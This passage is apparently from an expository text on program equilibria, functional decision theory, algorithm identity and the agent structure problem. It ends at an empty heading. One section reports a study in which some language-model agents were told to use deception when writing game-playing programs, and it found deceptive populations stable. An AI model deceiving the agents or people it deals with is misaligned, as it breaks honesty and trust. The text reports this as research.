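The three programs respond to different facts about an opponent. The table ranks them from the most to the least sensitive to how somebody wrote the opponent's code:

| Program | What it responds to | When it may treat equivalent opponents differently |
|---|---|---|
| Text-matcher | Text | One has a different variable name |
| FairBot_k | Provable behaviour | One needs a proof that is too long |
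| Simulator | Observed behaviour | One takes too long to run |

Suppose an opponent feeds the other program's code into a large neural network and cooperates if the output is positive. Even if the opponent does cooperate, proving it may require working through billions of multiplications, which would exceed FairBot_k's limit. The simulator only has to run the network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give this as a practical advantage of simulation, since proving anything about a large network's output may be difficult or impossible.

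The simulator comes closest to responding only to an opponent's decision function. If two opponents have the same probability of cooperating with it, it treats them alike, whatever their code. But running a program takes time, and real games may have a deadline. Filan took part in a tournament that disqualified programs that ran too long. In a game like that, the simulator has to give up on a slow opponent, just as the Predictor gave up on long-search.

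In a 2022 paper, Oesterheld examines whether programs built on different methods cooperate with each other. FairBot and the simulator do. Let A be "FairBot cooperates with the simulator" and B be "the simulator cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code gives □B → A. The simulator's code gives A → B, because it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's action. Together these give □B → B, so B is provable by Löb's theorem. FairBot therefore finds a proof of B, and both programs cooperate.

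PrudentBot needs a small change before it will cooperate with the simulator. Its second test requires a proof that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector, but the simulator sometimes cooperates unconditionally. Oesterheld relaxes the test to require defection only with a high enough probability. The text-matcher defects against all of these programs, and they defect against it except when the simulator cooperates unconditionally. Two players who want to cooperate can therefore choose different methods, as long as neither relies on matching text.

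### More than two players

Simulation is harder with three players. If a program has to run both of its opponents, each of those runs can start two more. With ε = 0.1, each program starts 1.8 others on average, so the tenth level down contains about 357 programs, and the process may never end.

A program could run just one opponent, chosen at random, but it might then punish the wrong one. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which Players 2 and 3 can each either cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8. If both cooperate, everyone gets 6. If only Player 2 defects, it gets 8 + 3 = 11. To deter this, Player 3 has to defect as well, and Player 1 has to take 3 points from Player 2 and give them to Player 3. Player 2 then gets only 5. But if Player 1's program runs only Player 2's and observes a defection, it can't tell whether Player 2 defected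 unprovoked or to punish Player 3.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the sequence starts 0.42, 0.77, 0.05. The count is 2, so the program treats this as the third round of an imaginary repeated game. To find out what happened in the first round, it runs all the programs on the sequence starting from 0.05, where the count is 0 and they act immediately. For the second round, it runs them on the sequence starting from 0.77. The results show which program defected first. The process ends because every simulation starts from a lower count.

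If such programs share random numbers, they can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than their threat point. This result is almost as general as Tennenholtz's theorem but doesn't depend on matching text. If each program has only its own random numbers, simulation can still sustain cooperation in the three-player example, but Cooper and colleagues prove that in some games it can't sustain every outcome that text-matching can. They leave open exactly which outcomes it can sustain.

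### Language models as programmers

Until recently, research on these games was mostly theoretical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models can read and write the programs. Their reading test used the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the code to get the correct answers.

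The test had three versions. The first used the original code, the second removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies, and the third replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for three of the models. "With reasoning" means that the prompt included an instruction to work through the problem before answering. OpenAI's o4-mini does this without such an instruction.

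| Model | Original code | Strategy names replaced | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, with reasoning | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Small, with reasoning | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |

Replacing every name lowered o4-mini's accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points, whereas renaming a single variable makes the text-matcher fail. So the models were mostly responding to what the code does. But they had no proof and didn't run the code, and even the best model got one strategy in eight wrong. When Mistral Small wasn't asked to reason, it got only 40.2% of the original strategies right, which is worse than random guessing.

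In the writing test, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. In each of ten meta-rounds, both agents wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous one, and the two programs then played ten rounds of a game. The experiment had ten independent runs. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped.

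All three types generally scored highest when their opponent was the cooperative type. The other two types took only moderate advantage of cooperative agents. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. The agents still responded to each other, but did so when writing their next programs. GPT-4o, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used as a judge, classified only 9.9% of the later strategies as independent of the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and ended up close to tit for tat.

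Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria. This claim is much weaker than Tennenholtz's, because their simulation compared only three types of agent and didn't check whether some other program would do better. They also acknowledge that the models may have learned tit for tat from their training data, which could have influenced the strategies.

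## Copies and calculators: which function does an agent compute?

Programs that read each other's code can find out whether they will both cooperate. Two players in separate rooms will make the same choice if one is a copy of the other, even though they can't find out anything about each other. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of how to choose when something elsewhere is computing the same answer. It relies on a notion of "the same function" that is hard to define.

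### An agent and its copy

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the theory with a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know they reason the same way, but they can't communicate.

A causal agent defects, because her choice has no effect in the other room. Her twin defects for the same reason, so each gets $1,000. Fiona, an agent who follows FDT, thinks of her own reasoning and her twin's as the same reasoning taking place twice. She cooperates, because each gets $1,000,000 if that reasoning ends in "cooperate" and only $1,000 if it ends in "defect".

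Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both show 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, if a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, her note depends on the sum too. A coincidental match isn't subjunctive dependence. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

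Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, define the expected utility of an action a under FDT as

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(F = a)) × U(s, a)

where s ranges over the possible states of the world and F is the output of the agent's decision function. The operation "do" sets F to a, recalculates everything that depends on F, and leaves the rest alone. Causal decision theory has almost the same formula, but it sets the agent's physical action instead of F, so the twin's choice stays fixed.

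Suppose there is a 1% chance that a slip makes the twin's choice differ from Fiona's. Then cooperating is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and defecting is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An evidential agent would get the same figures. In the case of the dangerous gene, however, Fiona would chew gum, like Gloria and unlike the evidential agent.

### A function or an algorithm?

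Yudkowsky and Soares call a decision the output of a "fixed mathematical decision function", which suggests a set of input-output pairs. But they also describe this function as a collection of rules and methods for getting from beliefs and goals to an action, which sounds like an algorithm, and elsewhere they call it a decision procedure or a decision process. Levinstein and Soares use both "function" and "algorithm". They write about the output of an agent's "decision function" in their abstract, but they describe agents as instances of a "decision algorithm" in their introduction, and their slogan is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

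Levinstein and Soares need both concepts, decision function and decision algorithm, in an example they take from James Joyce. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. They point out that the lesion can't change what FDT outputs, because brain damage doesn't affect which output a function pairs with an input. The lesion can only change which algorithm the agent runs.

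In their version, some people's algorithms automatically tend toward shooting and others' toward holding back, and the lesion changes how common each is. Either algorithm sometimes follows FDT's answer instead, and the lesion doesn't change how likely this is. Among the people who follow it, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 on average, so FDT recommends shooting. In this example the function is an ideal that an agent's actual algorithm may or may not follow.

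The choice of word makes no difference for exact copies, since they share a function, an algorithm and a text. It starts to matter when the other player is similar but not identical.

### Too few copies or too many

Suppose Fiona's opponent is an exact copy of her program, a copy with one variable renamed, a lookup table filled in by running her program on every input, or a "one-rule" program that always cooperates. If Fiona thinks her opponent computes her function, she expects their choices to vary together and cooperates. Otherwise she treats the opponent's choice as fixed and defects. The table shows which opponents count as computing her function under four standards, assuming she cooperates with her exact copy.

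| Standard | Exact copy | Renamed copy | Lookup table | One-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | Yes | No | No | No |
| Same steps | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Same output for every input | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same output in this problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Fiona cooperates |

The standard of "same text" is too strict. As with the text-matcher, one renamed variable would be enough to make both programs defect.

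Giving the same output in this problem is too loose a standard for computing the same function. With one input and two possible outputs, there are only two functions, so everything that cooperates computes the same one. Fiona would then cooperate with one-rule and get $1,000,000, when she could have had $1,001,000 because one-rule would have cooperated anyway. The standard is also circular, because whether one-rule computes her function depends on the choice she is trying to make.

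Requiring the same output for every input excludes one-rule, which cooperates even in problems where Fiona wouldn't. But it also excludes a faulty copy that differs from Fiona only in its answer to one chess problem, even though that copy is certain to make the same choice as her in this dilemma.

The lookup table shows that the input-output pairs aren't enough either. Its entry for this problem is "cooperate" because Fiona's program produced that answer. If somebody had filled in an identical table by rolling dice, its entry would match her choice only by coincidence, as with the pink calculators. Levinstein and Soares have a similar example, in which Death predicts which city a person will be in and waits there. They say that even if Death only looks up the city in a reliable appointment book, the book's entry depends on the person's decision procedure.

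Defining a function as a set of input-output pairs also creates a problem for Fiona's method, which asks what would happen if her decision function had a different output. A function that pairs this problem with "defect" is a different function from one that pairs it with "cooperate", just as a function that pairs 3 with 7 isn't "double". Identifying the function by its code doesn't help. If Fiona's program is deterministic, the fact that it outputs "cooperate" on this input is mathematical, so she still has to suppose something mathematically false.

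Even an exact copy may give a different answer if it gets a different input. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes an agent who has to take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but the agent can see that it contains a bomb. A predictor put the bomb there because a simulation of the agent chose Right, and such predictions are wrong only once in 10²⁴ cases. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left and burning to death, because if the agent's algorithm output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have output it too, and there would be no bomb. By this calculation, Left is better unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶.

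One commenter replied that this depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw a Left box without a bomb, it had a different input, so the agent can take Right when there is a bomb without changing what the simulation would have done. The two choices depend on the same output only if the simulation also saw a bomb. In that case, Abram Demski, who defends theories of this type, accepts the recommendation. He says an agent who objects is like a gambler who took an excellent bet, lost, and now calls it a bad bet. MacAskill considers the recommendation unacceptable because the agent already knows what is in each box and what will happen if it takes either one.

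*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) avoids the question of sameness by including the answer in the decision problem. Each problem includes dependence functions that map the agent's policy to the policies of the other parties. If a party's dependence function is the identity, that party is effectively a copy. The model doesn't distinguish exact copies from agents that merely act the same in all relevant situations. The dependence functions are enough to calculate which policy is best, but Fiona would first have to find out which one describes her opponent.

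### Between the code and the function

Counting two programs as the same if they carry out the same algorithm is a compromise between treating every program as distinct and grouping together all programs that compute the same function. Yanofsky thinks that how to group programs into algorithms between these extremes is subjective.

In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue that no precise grouping captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. For 20 and 6, the first remainder is 2, and 2 divides 6 exactly, so the answer is 2. The other version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. It goes from (20, 6) to (14, 6), (8, 6), (2, 6), (2, 4) and (2, 2),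 and gives the same answer after five subtractions.

Whether these are one algorithm or two can depend on the machine. A Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes naturally divides by repeated subtraction, so the two versions become identical. Blass and colleagues add that the answer can depend on what someone wants the algorithms for, and that a series of tiny changes can turn one algorithm into a very different one with no obvious point where it stops being the same.

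For Fiona, the purpose settles some cases. If her program and her twin's differ only in that hers finds a common divisor by division and her twin's by subtraction, their choices will match, so she doesn't need to know whether the two methods are the same algorithm. But if a deadline allows only three steps, the difference matters because the twin may not finish.

Others have proposed precise definitions for particular types of program. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, or records of a program's steps, so that differently written programs can express the same algorithm. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) gives a family of definitions, each capturing the ordinary idea to some degree.

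Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. He considers rules for rewriting programs, such as "add a comment", that never change the function a program computes, whichever program they are applied to. The complexity K of a rule is roughly the length of its shortest description. To get from program i to program j, we apply a series of rules s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, and the distance is

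d(i, j) = the lowest possible value of max(K(s₁), …, K(sₙ))

over all such series. For example, if one route uses nine rules with descriptions of 20 bits each and one rule of 300 bits, the distance is at most 300 bits. Programs that differ only in comments are close together, however many comments there are.

Doubrovinski proves that the programs for any given function include pairs that are arbitrarily far apart. We could turn program i into program j by adding the text of j to i as an inactive block, one character at a time, and then flipping a switch so that the computer runs j instead of i. A rule for flipping the switch has to be safe for every program, including those whose inactive block computes a different function. No algorithm can check in general whether the block computes the same function, so the rule has to contain specific information about the programs it applies to, which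 makes it long.

This distance has two properties that would suit FDT. First, replacing one part of a program with another implementation of the same function moves the whole program no further than the distance between the two parts, plus a constant. So Fiona's program and her twin's are at most about as far apart as the two versions of Euclid's method. Second, because the distance depends only on the most complex step, small steps never add up to a large distance. Any series of changes that leads from one program to a distant one therefore includes at least one change that is large by this measure, even if it looks trivial.

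Fiona couldn't use the measure, however. For functions defined on infinitely many inputs, Doubrovinski proves that no procedure can estimate the distance to within any fixed ratio, even with an oracle that reveals which programs halt. The distance also applies only to programs that compute exactly the same function, but a predictor's model of the agent is usually imperfect. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT needs a theory of similarity for such cases too, and that nobody has a complete one.

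### Two calculators and a rock

So far we have considered programs whose code we know. MacAskill argues that for physical devices there may be no fact about which algorithm they run. He imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

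If the minus sign means the same in both places, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. But if people in the foreign land write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, both calculators run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret them. He says that FDT's recommendation to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem would then depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

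The minus sign alone doesn't have this effect. Suppose the Predictor's simulation prints "both boxes" whenever Fiona's program prints "box B", and vice versa. The Predictor knows this and fills box B when the simulation prints "both boxes". We could say that the simulation runs Fiona's algorithm in another notation, or that it runs a different algorithm with the opposite answers. Under either description, the box is full in the same cases, so she has the same reason to take only box B. That reason depends on how the two outputs are related, and they don't have to be identical.

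But MacAskill thinks the same problem affects any account of when one process depends on another's output. If we can choose any interpretation, we can find a relation between Fiona and almost anything. Philosophers of mind had already made this point about computation in general. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock goes through four slightly different physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we let "A" mean "r₁ or r₃" and "B" mean "r₂ or r₄", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation isn't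 an intrinsic physical property and that an observer has to assign it.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's interpretation covers only what the rock actually did. An object implements an automaton only if it would also have gone through the right states had it started differently or received other inputs. A calculator that shows 7336 would have shown 4 if somebody had typed 2 + 2, but Putnam's interpretation includes nothing about what the rock would have done under other conditions. Chalmers conceded that this requirement is still too easy to meet if the automaton's states have no internal structure. He therefore also required states with several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the object, and the right causal relations between those parts.

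Chalmers's conditions would let Fiona ignore the rock. They also help with another of MacAskill's worries: some process in the US economy might happen to have the same structure as FDT's algorithm, so Fiona would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different choice. If the match covers only what the economy actually did, the economy doesn't implement her algorithm. But both interpretations of the foreign calculator satisfy the conditions, because its parts would respond as systematically to other sums. Chalmers's reply therefore reduces the number of algorithms we can attribute to a device, but not always to one.

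Demski admits that the indeterminacy is a big challenge and that ruling out the unwanted interpretations is one of the main obstacles. One of his two reasons for not abandoning FDT is that he needs facts about which computations are taking place for other purposes too, such as saying whether an organism is suffering. Someone who denies that there are such facts can't hold that minds are computations. This is a good reply to people who think minds are computations, but it gives others no reason to accept FDT.

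Demski's other reason is that probabilities are also partly subjective. Two Bayesians can start with different probabilities without either of them being wrong, and what would happen if an algorithm had a different output could be subjective in the same way. He concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse. The comparison is also limited, because evidence often brings two Bayesians closer together, and it isn't clear what evidence would do the same for two people who interpret a calculator differently.

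### Predicting without running anything

A predictor can predict an agent's choice without running anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill gives the example of a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting people are more like this than like a simulation, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. He thinks this undermines much of the original case for the theory.

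Levinstein and Soares accept this result in a similar example, where the predictor looks only at the agent's eye colour. The result is less damaging than MacAskill suggests. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot, a Scottish Fiona gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. Her choice doesn't change her nationality, so she gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

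Demski adds that some cases may lie in between. For example, 10% of Scots might have read a certain fairy tale as children that affects how they reason about such problems. If Fiona is one of them and supposes that her reasoning had reached a different conclusion, she might have to suppose that the other readers' reasoning did too. The Scottish average would then change slightly, though perhaps not by enough to change the prediction.

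MacAskill sees a further problem in such intermediate cases. He considers a series of mechanisms for filling the box, starting with something like a gene and gradually becoming more like a predictor that reasons about the agent. At some point in the series, he argues, a tiny physical change must make FDT switch from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski answers that every theory based on expected utility has such switches. If one option is worth 0.999 and another 1, a small change can reverse their order.

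Demski's comparison works only if dependence comes in degrees. Fiona prefers one box when the probability that the prediction matches her choice is above 50.05%. If that probability rises gradually along the series, the two options are worth almost the same where she switches, so an error there costs her little. But if a mechanism either computes her function or doesn't, the probability can jump, and a tiny change in the mechanism might be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. So Demski's answer depends on the missing theory of similarity.

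### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections. Under FDT, an agent who in fact cooperates must consider what would happen if a certain mathematical function had a different output. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why she shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who defects in this problem". That supposition is possible, since some agents do defect, and it is close to the "decision-types" that Yudkowsky's earlier agent Gloria compares.

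Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, but they argue that it has the same difficulty. The Predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function she actually uses. If she imagines using another function but leaves the prediction unchanged, she loses the link between her choice and the contents of the box. To keep the link, she has to imagine that the Predictor's model of her actual function also gave a different answer, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

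This reply is less effective against Schwarz's version, which doesn't require us to imagine a false calculation. If Fiona had always been the kind of agent who takes both boxes, the Predictor would have studied a different agent and predicted something else. But the same reasoning doesn't work with a twin. If Fiona supposes only that she herself is the kind of agent who defects, nothing follows about her twin. She would also have to assume that the two of them are still alike, and she would need a reason to hold their likeness fixed instead of her twin's character.

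Schwarz has several worries about impossible suppositions. In mathematics, people suppose something false to derive a contradiction from it, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime and show that there would then have to be a larger one. Everything follows from a contradiction, so if Fiona reasoned this way about a different output, she could conclude that box B would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars, and that it would contain a round square. If she remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, her probabilities become inconsistent. It also isn't clear how much else should change, such as whether, if FDT gave a different answer in this problem, it would still give the same answers in all others.

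Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. But nobody knows which one is, so Fiona's case is similar only until she works out what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should be almost certain that she takes one box, and she still has to consider what would happen if she took two.

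Demski mentions logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. He thinks it largely answers the worry about inconsistent probabilities, but says it has so far produced something closer to evidential decision theory than to FDT. He would consider the lack of a theory of impossible suppositions damning if other decision theories could do without one, but he thinks they can't. In his view, physics is mathematics, so a causal agent who imagines a different action is also imagining a mathematical falsehood. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that we can describe a physical system by equations and still ask what would happen if somebody suddenly changed its state, because the equations would stay the same.

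Schwarz's last worry is about whose choices change along with Fiona's. In his example, an agent knows that having children would make his life miserable, but has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the agent would probably never have been born, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends having children, and the agent ends up worse off than a causal agent who had none.

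If the son supposes only that he himself is the kind of person who has no children, his father's choice stays the same and he can avoid the misery. But if Fiona likewise supposes only something about herself, her twin's choice stays the same too. A defender of FDT who wants Fiona to cooperate, but doesn't want the son to follow his father, has to explain why the twin's choice should vary with Fiona's when the father's shouldn't vary with the son's. One possible explanation is that the son already knows he exists. But FDT can't always hold fixed what an agent already knows, since it recommends leaving the $1,000 behind even when the agent can see that box B is full. Schwarz doesn't need to explain the difference, because he thinks Fiona should defect.

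## Working back from behaviour to the algorithm

In most of the cases so far, we knew an agent's program and could work out its mapping. Suppose instead that an observer has only the mapping, which gives an action for every possible history, and wants to know what procedure produces it. Every computable function has infinitely many programs, so the observer can't identify the agent's program from the mapping alone. But the mapping may still constrain what is inside the agent. For example, if an agent's action depends on something that happened an hour ago, the agent must have stored some trace of it.

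### The smallest machine

These limits are easiest to find for finite automata. Tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, needs two states. The machine starts in state C. In each round, it takes the action for its current state, receives the opponent's move, and goes to the state listed in the column for that move.

| State | Action | If the opponent cooperates | If the opponent defects |
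|---|---|---|---|
| C | Cooperate | C | D |
| D | Defect | C | D |

A second machine has four states, named after the opponent's last two moves, with the latest move second. It starts in CC.

| State | Action | If the opponent cooperates | If the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | Cooperate | CC | CD |
| CD | Defect | DC | DD |
| DC | Cooperate | CC | CD |
| DD | Defect | DC | DD |

Suppose the opponent cooperates, defects twice and cooperates again. The first machine goes through the states C, C, D, D, C, and the four-state machine goes through CC, CC, CD, DD, DC. Both cooperate twice, defect twice and then cooperate. They act the same way against every opponent, because the four-state machine's action depends only on the second letter of its state.

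The observer can find the smallest machine from the mapping alone. Two histories are equivalent if the mapping gives the same actions after both, whatever the opponent does from then on. Tit for tat's histories fall into two classes, those that end in a defection by the opponent and all the others. A machine needs at least one state for each class, because it behaves the same way after any two histories that leave it in the same state. One state per class is enough, because equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same move is added to both, so the current class and the move determine the next class. All machines with the minimum number of states are therefore identical except for the names of their states.

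We can shrink a larger machine by first grouping the states that have the same action. Here the groups are CC with DC, and CD with DD. We then check whether, on every input, the states in a group all move to the same group. They do, so each group becomes one state, giving the two-state machine. If they didn't, we would split the group and check again.

But the mapping doesn't reveal which machine is running. The four-state machine stores the opponent's move before last, although this never affects its actions. The extra memory could be useful to an owner who wants a more forgiving player. Changing the action for CD to "cooperate" produces a machine that defects only after two defections in a row. The two-state machine can't be changed to do this without adding a state, because the strategy needs at least three.

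The smallest machine also leaves out any calculation within a step. The vacuum cleaner's four-row mapping needs no memory between steps, so the dirt-first, location-first and look-ahead algorithms all have the same smallest machine, even though only look-ahead compares alternatives.

A real observer can test an agent only for a limited time, and an agent might play tit for tat for 999 rounds and then defect forever. Knowing a limit on the agent's number of states solves this problem. If two machines with m and n states can ever act differently against the same moves, some sequence of moves makes them do so within the first m + n − 1 rounds. Tit for tat needs only two states, so an observer who knows that an agent has at most four can check whether it plays tit for tat by trying all 16 sequences of four opposing moves, restarting the agent before each one.

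### Agents with the same memory

Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, classifies agents with memory in another way. Each agent has a set M of memory states, a function π that gives an action for each memory state, and a function U that gives the next memory state from the current one, the action and the observation that follows. Two agents with the same M are equivalent if, from any memory state and in any deterministic environment, one step gives both the same new memory state, environment state and reward.

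Tit for tat can be described with M = {C, D} and the opponent's move as the observation. U then needs eight rows, one for each combination of memory state, own action and observation. But the agent always cooperates in C and defects in D, so it never uses the four rows for defecting in C or cooperating in D. Two agents that differ only in those rows are equivalent. With two memory states, two actions and two observations, there are 2² × 2⁸ = 1,024 possible agents, which form 64 equivalence classes of 16 agents each.

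Wilson proves that each class corresponds to exactly one "process function", an object that physicists use to study causal order. For an agent, it is

w(m, o) = (U(m, π(m), o), π(m))

where m is the current memory state and o the observation. Putting π(m) in place of the action removes the unused rows. Wilson treats w as a higher-order function, meaning one whose input is itself a function. Its input is the environment's rule for turning actions into observations, and its output is a function from the old memory state to the new one.

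To be a process function, w must leave exactly one consistent observation for each such rule and memory state. This condition prevents an action from depending on the observation that follows it. Suppose an agent did a₁ if the next observation was going to be o₁, and a₂ if it was going to be o₂. An environment could produce o₁ after a₁ and o₂ after a₂, so both observations would be consistent.

Wilson calls equivalent agents "behaviourally" equivalent, but the definition separates some agents that no opponent could tell apart:

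| Two versions of tit for tat | Same actions for every history? | Equivalent for Wilson? |
|---|---|---|
| They differ only in unused rows of U | Yes | Yes |
| They calculate π and U by different methods | Yes | Yes |
| One has the names of its two states swapped | Yes | No |
| One has two states and the other has four | Yes | The definition doesn't apply |

Swapping the names matters because the definition compares memory states directly. The two-state and four-state machines have different memory sets, so the definition can't compare them.

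The rows that w omits would matter if an agent could fail to carry out its choice. Suppose tit for tat chooses to cooperate, but a fault makes it defect. Its next memory state then comes from one of the omitted rows. One agent might still record the opponent's move, while an equivalent one might go to D whatever the opponent did. Such faults never happen in Wilson's model, because agents always do what they choose. Wilson also says that w encodes an agent's "decision-making procedure". This is only loosely true, because w is the same for every program that computes π and U.

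### Does agent-like behaviour need an agent-like architecture?

Counting states can't tell us whether a machine plans. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that such an architecture might consist of a model of the world, a goal, and a search for an output that leads to the goal according to the model. Look-ahead roughly fits this description. *Agent structure problem*, a reference page on the question, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture" and states it more cautiously, saying that a system with agent-like behaviour *probably* has agent-like structure.

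The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table, like the one in Block's conversation machine, that could behave like an agent without any model, goal or search. Garrabrant doesn't think this directly refutes the conjecture, because an agent-like search may be the only way to produce such a table. A program that prints every possible table doesn't refute it either, since somebody would have to search the output for a good one. In his longer version of the conjecture, the agent-like architecture must be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

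The longer version is more plausible but less useful to our observer, who wanted to know whether the agent itself is searching. It would imply only that a search took place somewhere, and a programmer could have done that search years ago.

Whether the conjecture is true also depends on how broadly we define "world model" and "search". A commenter gave the example of the Sphex wasp, which always responds to the same stimulus in the same way. We could say that natural selection did the searching and that the lives of earlier wasps served as the world model. The commenter thought the conjecture was almost bound to be true if a world model can be anything that carries information about the world and search can be any process that yields information about outcomes. Garrabrant wanted his definition to include evolution, but he suspected that evolution alone may not produce behaviour much more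 agent-like than the wasp's unless it first produces something that does its own searching.

Readers of John Wentworth's 2022 restatement, *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, proposed similar cases, including a virus that reliably steers a large population towards coughing but doesn't choose actions for their consequences. We could exclude the virus by defining agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce, but that would make the conjecture true by definition. Garrabrant mostly doubted that any definitions would make the conjecture true, useful and faithful to the original question.

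### Limiting the length of the program

Alex Altair tried to make this question more precise in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. He starts with large classes of policies and environments. Here a "policy" has internal workings, as it does for Hutter. Every policy runs in every environment for t steps and receives a score for its overall performance. He then discards the policies with low scores and asks what the remaining ones have in common.

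A lookup table can pass this test, since any successful policy can be written as a table that makes the same choices. Altair therefore also limits the length of a policy's description. Because a table's length grows exponentially with time, a low enough limit excludes it. He suggests that if a shorter policy behaves the same way, its structure comes from whatever pattern made the compression possible.

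Let G be a policy's degree of agent structure, which would be high for a policy that plans with a world model and some representation of its values, and about zero for a table. Altair hopes to find a function g such that every policy in the class satisfies

G ≥ g(t, r, L)

where L is the length of the policy's description and r is how far its performance falls short of the ideal after t steps. The claim is trivial if g is always zero. In the interesting case, g rises towards the value for an ideal agent as the policies run for longer, come closer to the ideal and have shorter descriptions. The length limit can't fall too far, however, because no ten-line program would do well in every environment. Altair suggests keeping it at least as high as the length of some ideal agent.

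Nobody on the team proved a theorem of this kind. Altair says there isn't even a conjecture yet, because he hasn't defined most of the terms, including the degree of agent structure. He expects some version of the idea to be true, but says a disproof would be just as exciting. Some policies might reach perfect performance in the limit without any agent structure.

The vacuum cleaner shows why the length limit isn't enough on its own. A limit of a few hundred characters would exclude the ten-step table but keep dirt-first, which contains no predictions or comparisons. Lowering the limit further would probably exclude look-ahead, the more agent-like program, before dirt-first, because look-ahead also needs instructions for predicting and scoring actions.

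Altair proposes handling such cases by making the environments more diverse. His example is mazes without loops, where following the left-hand wall always leads to the end. If the class of environments contained only such mazes, this rule would pass every test. The conjecture therefore requires environments so varied that no short rule like this works in all of them. Diversity might also replace the length limit, since a finite table has no rows for situations its designer didn't anticipate.

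### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

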